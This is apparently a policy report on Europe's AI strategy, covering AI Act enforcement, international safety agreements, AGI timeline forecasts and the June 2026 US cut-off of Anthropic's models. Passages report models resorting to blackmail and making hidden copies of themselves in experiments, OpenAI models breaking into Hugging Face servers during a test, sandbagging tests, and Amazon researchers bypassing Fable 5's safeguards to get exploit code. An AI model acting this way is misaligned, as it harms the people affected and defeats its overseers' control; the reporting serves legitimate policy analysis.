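The reply is weakest on security. An attacker needs only one copy of a powerful model and a few people who can use it, and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Europe could have the world's most productive factories and still be unable to protect their computers.

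## The case for shaping AI through rules and international agreements

Some of those attackers will use models that American companies trained and tested, so Europe's security depends partly on how careful those companies are. The EU can set conditions for selling to Europeans, and its governments can seek agreements with other countries. Supporters of the fourth position think law and diplomacy suit Europe best because it already has a rich market and experienced regulators, and because inspectors cost far less than data centres.

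The Commission leaned toward this approach in the cybersecurity plan it adopted on 7 July 2026. The Record reports that the Commission would enforce existing rules, without new legislation, and that the EU would use its market of around 450 million customers to pursue its interests.

### Which models face the strictest rules

The AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, tell the companies that build on it what they need to know, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could harm society on a large scale.

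The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A developer can try to persuade the AI Office that its model is behind the frontier. Models made purely for research are exempt.

Mistral's Large 4 is probably close to this threshold, though it is well behind the frontier. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, and developers of large models now often use that many. The people who led the drafting of the EU's guidance have acknowledged that the threshold is too low to single out the most dangerous models, and the Commission plans to raise it over time.

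Article 55 of the act gives developers of these models four extra duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. The article is short, so a company has to guess how much testing is enough.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a detailed guide to complying with the act. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with advice from industry and civil society, according to the AI Futures blog, run by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A company may comply in some other way, but it should expect closer scrutiny if it does.

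| | What the developer does | What the AI Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Writes detailed scenarios for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The company's safety framework |
| Tests | Measures what the model can do and what it tends to do, such as hiding its abilities, and brings in outside evaluators | The results, within three weeks of release |
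| Forecasts | Estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk | The estimate and the reasons for it |
| Security | Protects the model against insiders and attackers who don't work for a state | The measures and why they should be enough |
| Incidents | Watches for theft, escape and serious harm | A report within days |

Much of this work must be "at least state-of-the-art". If one company finds a better way to catch a model that hides its abilities, the AI Office can expect the others to adopt it. But because this standard depends on what competitors do, it could stagnate if none of them had a reason to improve.

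OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the act if they sell in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

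Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines. It can also restrict access to a model, and a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

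OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion if its revenue held at the current pace for a year. For Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be $12 billion, because the limit is based on all of a company's revenue, including advertising. The fines are therefore the biggest threat to companies that earn most of their money outside AI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced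 models. Others, on copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had avoided earlier voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. A company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer.

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a journalist who asked what the Commission could do. He told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model yet, which is unsurprising after four months.

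The power to order a model's withdrawal is also hard to use. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw its best model, European customers would lose access overnight, as they did after the American order in June. The Commission could probably justify that only if the model was clearly dangerous. It could stop further distribution of an open-weight model, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

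### Have the rules changed practice elsewhere?

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow them, and if one version of a product is cheaper to make than two, it follows them everywhere. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers worldwide. Other governments may then copy the rules, since their own companies already comply.

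The effect depends on how easily a company can treat Europeans differently. A company can easily switch off a feature for users in Europe, but it can't protect a model's weights from theft only there, and once it has tested whether a model helps people make weapons, the results apply in every market. The Code's provisions on security and testing should therefore benefit people outside Europe too.

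It is hard to show that the Code has changed how frontier developers behave. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a plan for what to do if its models became dangerous, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about a year. The experts who wrote the Code then based much of it on these policies. xAI is a more plausible example of the Code's influence. It adopted its first official safety policy in August 2025, shortly after signing the Code's safety chapter, though it had published a draft months earlier.

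California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law resembles the European approach, but California's legislators had been working on AI safety bills since early 2024, so they might well have passed something similar without the EU.

The EU has turned voluntary promises, which companies can change, into duties it can enforce. The AI Futures blog notes that even Anthropic, which takes its policy relatively seriously, has already retreated from one of its original commitments. The Code is also broader than the company policies in force when it came out, none of which considered all four of its dangers.

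Companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the EU, and Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until the following spring.

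These delays had little to do with the AI Act's rules for frontier models, which did not yet apply. Google and Meta were dealing mainly with privacy law, and Apple blamed a law on competition in digital markets. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulation, because annoyed customers put pressure on legislators. Still, a hospital waiting for a tool is affected the same way whichever European law caused the delay. The best-known interruptions of 2026, however, the June export order and the delayed access to Mythos, came from the United States.

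### Does disclosure make Europe readier?

The best argument for the Code may be that it gives governments information they would otherwise lack. The AI Futures blog argues that officials can prepare for what comes next if they watch capabilities rise, but probably can't respond well if a company first contacts them in an emergency. The researchers building the next models are among the people best placed to predict them, and the Code requires them to share their forecasts with the AI Office. A forecast that a model will soon be able to attack power grids would give Europe time to strengthen its defences.

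The first public test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it was not encouraging. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because the models were being tested and the act mainly concerns models on the European market. The act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. The complaint still points to a real gap, since companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

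Even for released models, test results can reach the AI Office up to three weeks after Europeans start using the model. The office would have to pass any warning about a military danger to national governments before anyone could act on it.

The AI Futures blog expects the gap to widen as companies approach AGI, because their best models will become more expensive to run and may earn them more when used for research than when sold. A company that releases no new model in Europe would not have to submit a new model report. It might also ignore a 3% fine, cite national security, or leave the European market altogether, so control over market access would by then give Europe little leverage.

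However, some benefits would outlast this loss of influence. A company that has hired a safety team and written down how its models might escape has no reason to discard that work when it stops selling to Europeans. The documents would also still exist if the American government suddenly needed them. But Europe would then depend on Washington to share what it learned from them, so the disclosure rules are most useful to Europe while companies still release their best models there.

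### What the rules cost European firms

Many European business leaders think the AI Act holds them back. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of it for two years. But Mistral signed the Code of Practice that month, so it evidently found the rules for its own models acceptable.

Compliance is easier for large companies because they can spread the cost over more revenue. Suppose a developer needs 50 specialists at €200,000 a year each to meet its duties. The total of €10 million a year would be a little over 1% of the revenue Mistral hopes to be earning by the end of 2026, but only about 0.02% of OpenAI's. The Code reduces the disadvantage for smaller developers by requiring less of those further behind the frontier. It also sets no security requirements for models weaker than an available open-weight one, since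 thieves would have little reason to steal them.

Data protection law offers stronger evidence that European rules can slow innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But that law applies to almost any business with customers, while the strictest rules for AI models apply to a handful of developers.

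Most European companies use AI or build small products with it. They worry more about the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The digital omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the act, delayed these rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI inside regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

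The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit content about people without their consent.

A delay gives unprepared companies more time, but it doesn't clarify what they will have to do. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as the contact point for supervising AI systems. A small manufacturer in one of the other 19 might reasonably have postponed an AI product because it had nobody to ask. Clear guidance might have helped it more than the extra year.

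The two sets of rules affect such different companies that Europe could simplify one and keep the other strict. Exempting a hospital's scheduling software from paperwork would not weaken the tests on a model that can write cyberweapons. The political debate is often about whether to defend or cut back the AI Act as a whole, which makes this combination harder to argue for.

### The Paris Call

EU law can't regulate a model that an American company uses only in the United States or that a Chinese company never sells in Europe. Regulating such models requires agreements with other countries, and European governments promoted two in the autumn of 2026.

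On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches dangerous thresholds. The original list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

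French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second on 9 November. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to hold developers accountable and share information about serious incidents.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six countries to sign (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, as it no longer included Japan's Sakana AI.

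*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the declaration, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. It contains no deadlines, penalties or shared limit on acceptable risk. Developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will merely explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

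For OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the declaration repeats what the AI Act already requires. The exception is a promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. EU law is weakest there, so this promise could matter more than the rest of the text if someone checked that the companies kept it, but the declaration doesn't name anyone to do so.

### The UN proposal

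At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to set up credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports.

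The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should use two new UN bodies for this. One is a Global Dialogue in which every country has a say, and the other is a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Many poorer countries, however, care at least as much about getting access to AI as about its risks, and participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips so that every country would have some computing power.

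A year is very little time. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, even though it had only 27 governments and already had a parliament and courts to settle disputes. The General Assembly can't bind its members on AI, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision in the Security Council. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will decide whether to pursue the proposal.

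### Could Europe broker between Washington and Beijing?

An agreement that left out the United States and China would bind almost nobody who builds frontier AI. Some Europeans therefore hope to bring the two together. Both governments have reasons to fear AI that criminals can use or that nobody controls, but each suspects the other of wanting a pause only to catch up or pull ahead. A third party could propose terms that neither would accept from its rival and supply inspectors both might tolerate.

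Europeans have brought the United States and China into the same agreement before. The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which both countries joined. In 2023, Britain got both to sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. But the first Trump administration left the Iran agreement in 2018, and European governments couldn't save it, even though they set up a special payment channel to keep trade with Iran going.

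Washington may not want a broker this time either. In September President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

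If the United States and China want a deal, they can talk directly. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed without European help that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China also has reason to doubt that Europe is neutral, since most EU countries rely on the United States for their defence and the Dutch government restricts sales of ASML's machines to Chinese firms. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates might look more impartial to Beijing.

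Europe might have more success with the technical side of an agreement. Inspectors would need ways to check what a data centre is doing without learning the owner's secrets, and European laboratories could develop and test these methods before any deal exists. But the Commission concedes that most independent evaluators of AI models are outside the EU, and it does not plan to support European evaluation capacity until 2027.

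European governments would also have to agree among themselves. Only three of the EU's 27 members were on the November list for the Paris Call. Germany and the Commission had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call seven weeks earlier, but neither was among the first signatories in Paris.

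## How soon AI could transform economies and militaries

New laws and data-centre permits take years in Europe. Whether that is fast enough depends on when AI will be able to transform an economy or an army. Some serious forecasters currently defend dates close to 2028, and others defend dates close to 2050. If the earlier date is right, only preparations that Europe starts now and can finish quickly will help. If the later date is right, chips bought in a hurry today will have been obsolete for two decades by then.

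### The RAND Europe window

In late 2025, Negele and colleagues concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, with a real chance that it would come sooner. They reached this judgment by comparing other people's forecasts, then looking for anything that would stop AI progress before it reached AGI.

The forecasts came mainly from two reviews. In 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from five groups, including leaders of AI companies, who expected AGI within two to five years. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave AGI about a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was about 50 years away, but by late 2024 the median date was 2031. Epoch AI's 2023 review separated mathematical models from personal judgements. Combining the models produced an 8% chance of transformative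 AI by 2030 and a median date in the 2080s, while the judgements produced a 25% chance by 2030 and a median date in the mid-2040s.

Negele and colleagues then examined the three inputs to AI progress. Each year, developers had been using about five times as much training compute and 3.6 times as much data as the year before. Better methods also let them get the same result with about a third of the compute each year, so compute and methods together had the effect of a 15-fold annual increase in compute. Each trend could slow, because power and money may limit compute, developers have already used most of the good text on the internet, and new ideas may become harder to find. But the researchers found no obstacle that would clearly halt progress. Reinforcement learning, for example, eases the shortage of data by letting models produce their own practice material, though it works best where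 software can check the answers.

### What newer measurements show

The most cited measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Negele and colleagues used METR's earlier finding that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, they wrote, AI would manage month-long software tasks by 2031, perhaps enough to automate much of AI research.

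In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can manage, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers can be checked. A working month is about 165 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, so if the trend continues, AI would manage such tasks a month long around September 2027.

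The trend holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has almost as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Models' horizons therefore rose through that range faster than their abilities improved, but today's best models are far beyond it.

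A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could finish in two hours. An experienced employee would often need less time and would also know things that aren't in the instructions.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, benchmark-based estimates of the task length the same models can handle are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply that, at that success rate, AI can do only about 12 minutes of real research work at OpenAI and nine at Google. However, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents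 completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models.

These figures are compatible if AI finishes many long jobs but still fails at a fair number of short ones. Researchers who can check the results will gain a lot from such an assistant, but a company that wanted to replace its researchers would need a far more reliable one.

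AI also seems weaker at deciding what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

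METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress in AI research about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small public experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between two models, but it comes from a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal.

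### Why forecasts differ by more than 20 years

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

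The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel included 339 experts. The institute's forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) are far more cautious. The table also includes the goal that OpenAI set itself in *Research acceleration* (2026).

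| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues, late 2025 | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | plausibly 2030–2040, or earlier |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | company goal: March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
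| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | median 2047, if it happens this century |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. AI research is one job, while a milestone that covers every desk occupation is met only when AI can do the last of them. But the AI Futures Project and the panel also disagree about the technology. The project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet the project thinks AI could reach it two decades earlier.

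The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's November reports, and its near-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models passed three hours in April and seem on track for six by the end of the year. At METR's current doubling time, they would pass eight hours early in 2027. Todd scored forecasts from the past 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

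The panel could still be right about 2050, because people who underestimate AI's progress on tests may correctly judge how slowly it will change workplaces. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

The AI Futures Project has made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal, largely because of one report with most of its best evidence blacked out. The new forecasts may be right, but another report could push the dates back again.

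Forecasts also depend on the method used. The group's simple models extend recent trends and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Such models work well until something interrupts the trend, so much of the disagreement is about what might interrupt it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people often combine: that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because researchers have to test ideas on chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest views of how much experiments limit progress. He still thinks a later shortage of compute is plausible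 and an explosion in AI ability is far from inevitable.

The RAND window is still reasonable for European planning on most cognitive work, but the "or earlier" in it deserves more weight than it did a year ago. Automated AI research before 2030 now looks likely enough that the EU's next budget should account for it, though a transformed economy by then looks much less likely.

### Some dangers don't need AGI

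On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. That April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on its small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. But models advanced from the easy network to the hardest one in less than eight months. Many hospitals and power companies would need longer than that to replace an old computer system, so it matters little to them whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

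### How AGI could shift power

Economies could grow faster if AI removed the shortage of workers. A country that doubles its machines but not its workforce usually gets less than twice the output. If AI and robots could do all the work more cheaply than people, the country could keep expanding its workforce by building more of them. Negele and colleagues cite forecasts of growth above 10% a year. An economy growing at 10% would be 2.6 times as large after a decade, while one growing at 1%, about the eurozone's recent pace, would be only 10% larger.

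At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 1.1–1.6% to GDP in total over ten years. AGI as Negele and colleagues define it wouldn't build houses or care for patients, so a shortage of people for physical work would still hold back growth. Governments might also slow automation to protect jobs and tax revenue. The higher forecasts therefore depend on capable robots and on governments allowing rapid automation, as well as on better software.

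Automated research could widen an early lead. One theoretical study cited by Negele and colleagues gives a 40% chance that AI doing AI research could compress three years of AI progress into four months. A country with such systems might then also pull ahead in chips, medicines and weapons. However, the study is about AI progress, and sciences that depend on physical trials can't move that fast.

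Armies could use advanced AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and run supply lines. They might field huge numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, or so many decoys that an enemy couldn't tell which targets were real. Some analysts expect advanced AI to give a decisive military advantage, because automated research could produce new weapons faster than an opponent could adapt. They point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world.

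Critics reply that Iraq's forces also had poor training, weak command and low morale. Very few weapons have changed the balance of power immediately, and a country still has to manufacture new ones and train its army to use them. Experts disagree about whether AI would make nuclear war more or less likely. It could help a country protect its nuclear forces but also leave leaders less time to decide.

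Fear of falling behind could be dangerous even if the leader's advantage turned out to be small. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might restrict the rival's access to chips, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or even start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, much as nuclear deterrence does. Critics think sabotaging a rival's project would be very hard and threatening to do so might escalate a crisis. If Europe hosted a large share of America's frontier data centres, some of the targets would be in Europe.

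The same AI model can help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. A bank can use it to find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals exploit them, and the bank has the advantage of full access to those systems. It loses that advantage if it gets the model months late or can't install the fixes. AI may therefore favour rich, well-run organisations over attackers while leaving small hospitals and town councils worse off.

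Power could also move from governments to companies. If AI replaced most workers, income would shift from wages to the owners of chips and models. Those owners might then gain political influence as voters lost bargaining power. In the most extreme scenario, a small group could seize a state using AI systems secretly loyal to it. These arguments are still largely theoretical. Ordinary taxes, open-weight models and competition between developers could all limit a company's power. But European governments would find it harder than Washington to tax the companies that profit most, because most of them are American.

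Finally, people could lose control of the AI systems themselves. In experiments by Anthropic, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when something threatened their goals, and Apollo Research found models making hidden copies of themselves. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so some scepticism about them is reasonable. In July, though, OpenAI's models broke into real servers at Hugging Face during a test, which is harder to dismiss. People could also lose control without the systems rebelling, if officials came to rely on AI advice they no longer knew enough to question.

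### The Europe 2031 scenario

*Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story published on 11 June 2026, illustrates several of these mechanisms. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes the story's main character as a Commission official who can't persuade her bosses to take AI seriously. Over the five years of the story, the United States takes the lead in AI for cognitive work and China in AI for physical work. Washington rations Europe's access to compute, and both powers put pressure on ASML. American AI companies buy European carmakers and turn their plants into robot factories. Job losses follow, then another eurozone crisis and growing anger at the EU.

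There is solid evidence for some of the story, including Europe's shortage of chips and the American order in June. But that order was brief and was not aimed at Europe. The story also depends on the assumptions that Washington would deliberately ration compute to its allies and that chips will stay scarce enough for American companies to give up European customers.

The scenario's largest assumption is that AI will match or exceed the impact of the industrial revolution within years rather than decades. Today's trends support this for software and parts of research, but not yet for car plants. It also assumes that Europe does little in response, which suits a warning but makes the story a poor forecast. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, said the aim was to "wake up the European continent". He also co-wrote the RAND Europe report, so the scenario is not independent support for it.

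### What makes sense on either timeline

Europe can act before it knows when AI will transform economies and militaries. It should strengthen the cyber defences of hospitals, banks and power grids now, since the UK institute's result already justifies the expense. Permits and grid connections are also worth getting early, because a factory can use the connection if AI falls short of expectations. Chips lose value quickly, so Europe can wait to buy them until customers need them.

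The scenario also recommends Denmark's "flexicurity" system, in which companies can dismiss people fairly easily but the state pays generous unemployment benefits and retrains them. This would help workers who lose their jobs to AI as well as those who lose them to Chinese electric cars. But it is expensive, and unions would have good reason to demand the benefits before accepting easier dismissals. A fallback AI model would also be useful on most timelines, at a modest cost of around €3 billion.

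The value of an €800 billion frontier programme depends much more on when transformative AI arrives. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, most of the programme's data centres would still lack permits when AI took over AI research. If the forecasting panel is right about 2050, Europe has time to train researchers, reform its capital markets and wait for cheaper chips. A crash programme would be most useful if transformative AI arrived in the early to mid-2030s, late enough for Europe to finish building but too soon for a slower approach to work.

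## Whether access can be cut off

A fallback model is worth paying for only if Europe might lose access to the American ones. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Europe lost access to both for almost three weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a government cutting off a frontier model.

### Waiting for Mythos

European authorities were already waiting for access to an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, when the order came. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a coalition of more than 40 organisations including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and let them use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the first users were mainly American, including government agencies and several banks. Britain's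 AI Security Institute could also test the model, but no EU authority could.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered it after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. But ENISA couldn't use the model until the EU set up suitable safeguards.

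The two sides also had to agree on how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. An agency that asks a model to find security flaws in its network may also reveal them to the model's owner.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order that created a voluntary process for AI companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

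Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and acted quickly.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, or 11:21 p.m. in Brussels, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

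On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers whose names it had given the government. The Record says Washington imposed this restriction and later withdrew it, but OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and called the limit a short-term step. Either way, most Europeans had to wait. They could evidently buy GPT-5.6 by mid-July, because *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) describes the GPT-5.6 Sol version as competing with Fable 5 for subscribers.

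The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. In exchange, the company promised to find and deal with security risks, to tell officials about any malicious activity it saw, and to help work out standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model.

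| 2026 | Fable 5: American customers | Fable 5: European customers | Mythos 5: approved US organisations | Mythos 5: ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | yes | yes | yes | offered, not yet usable |
| 12–26 June | no | no | no | no |
| 26–30 June | no | no | yes | no |
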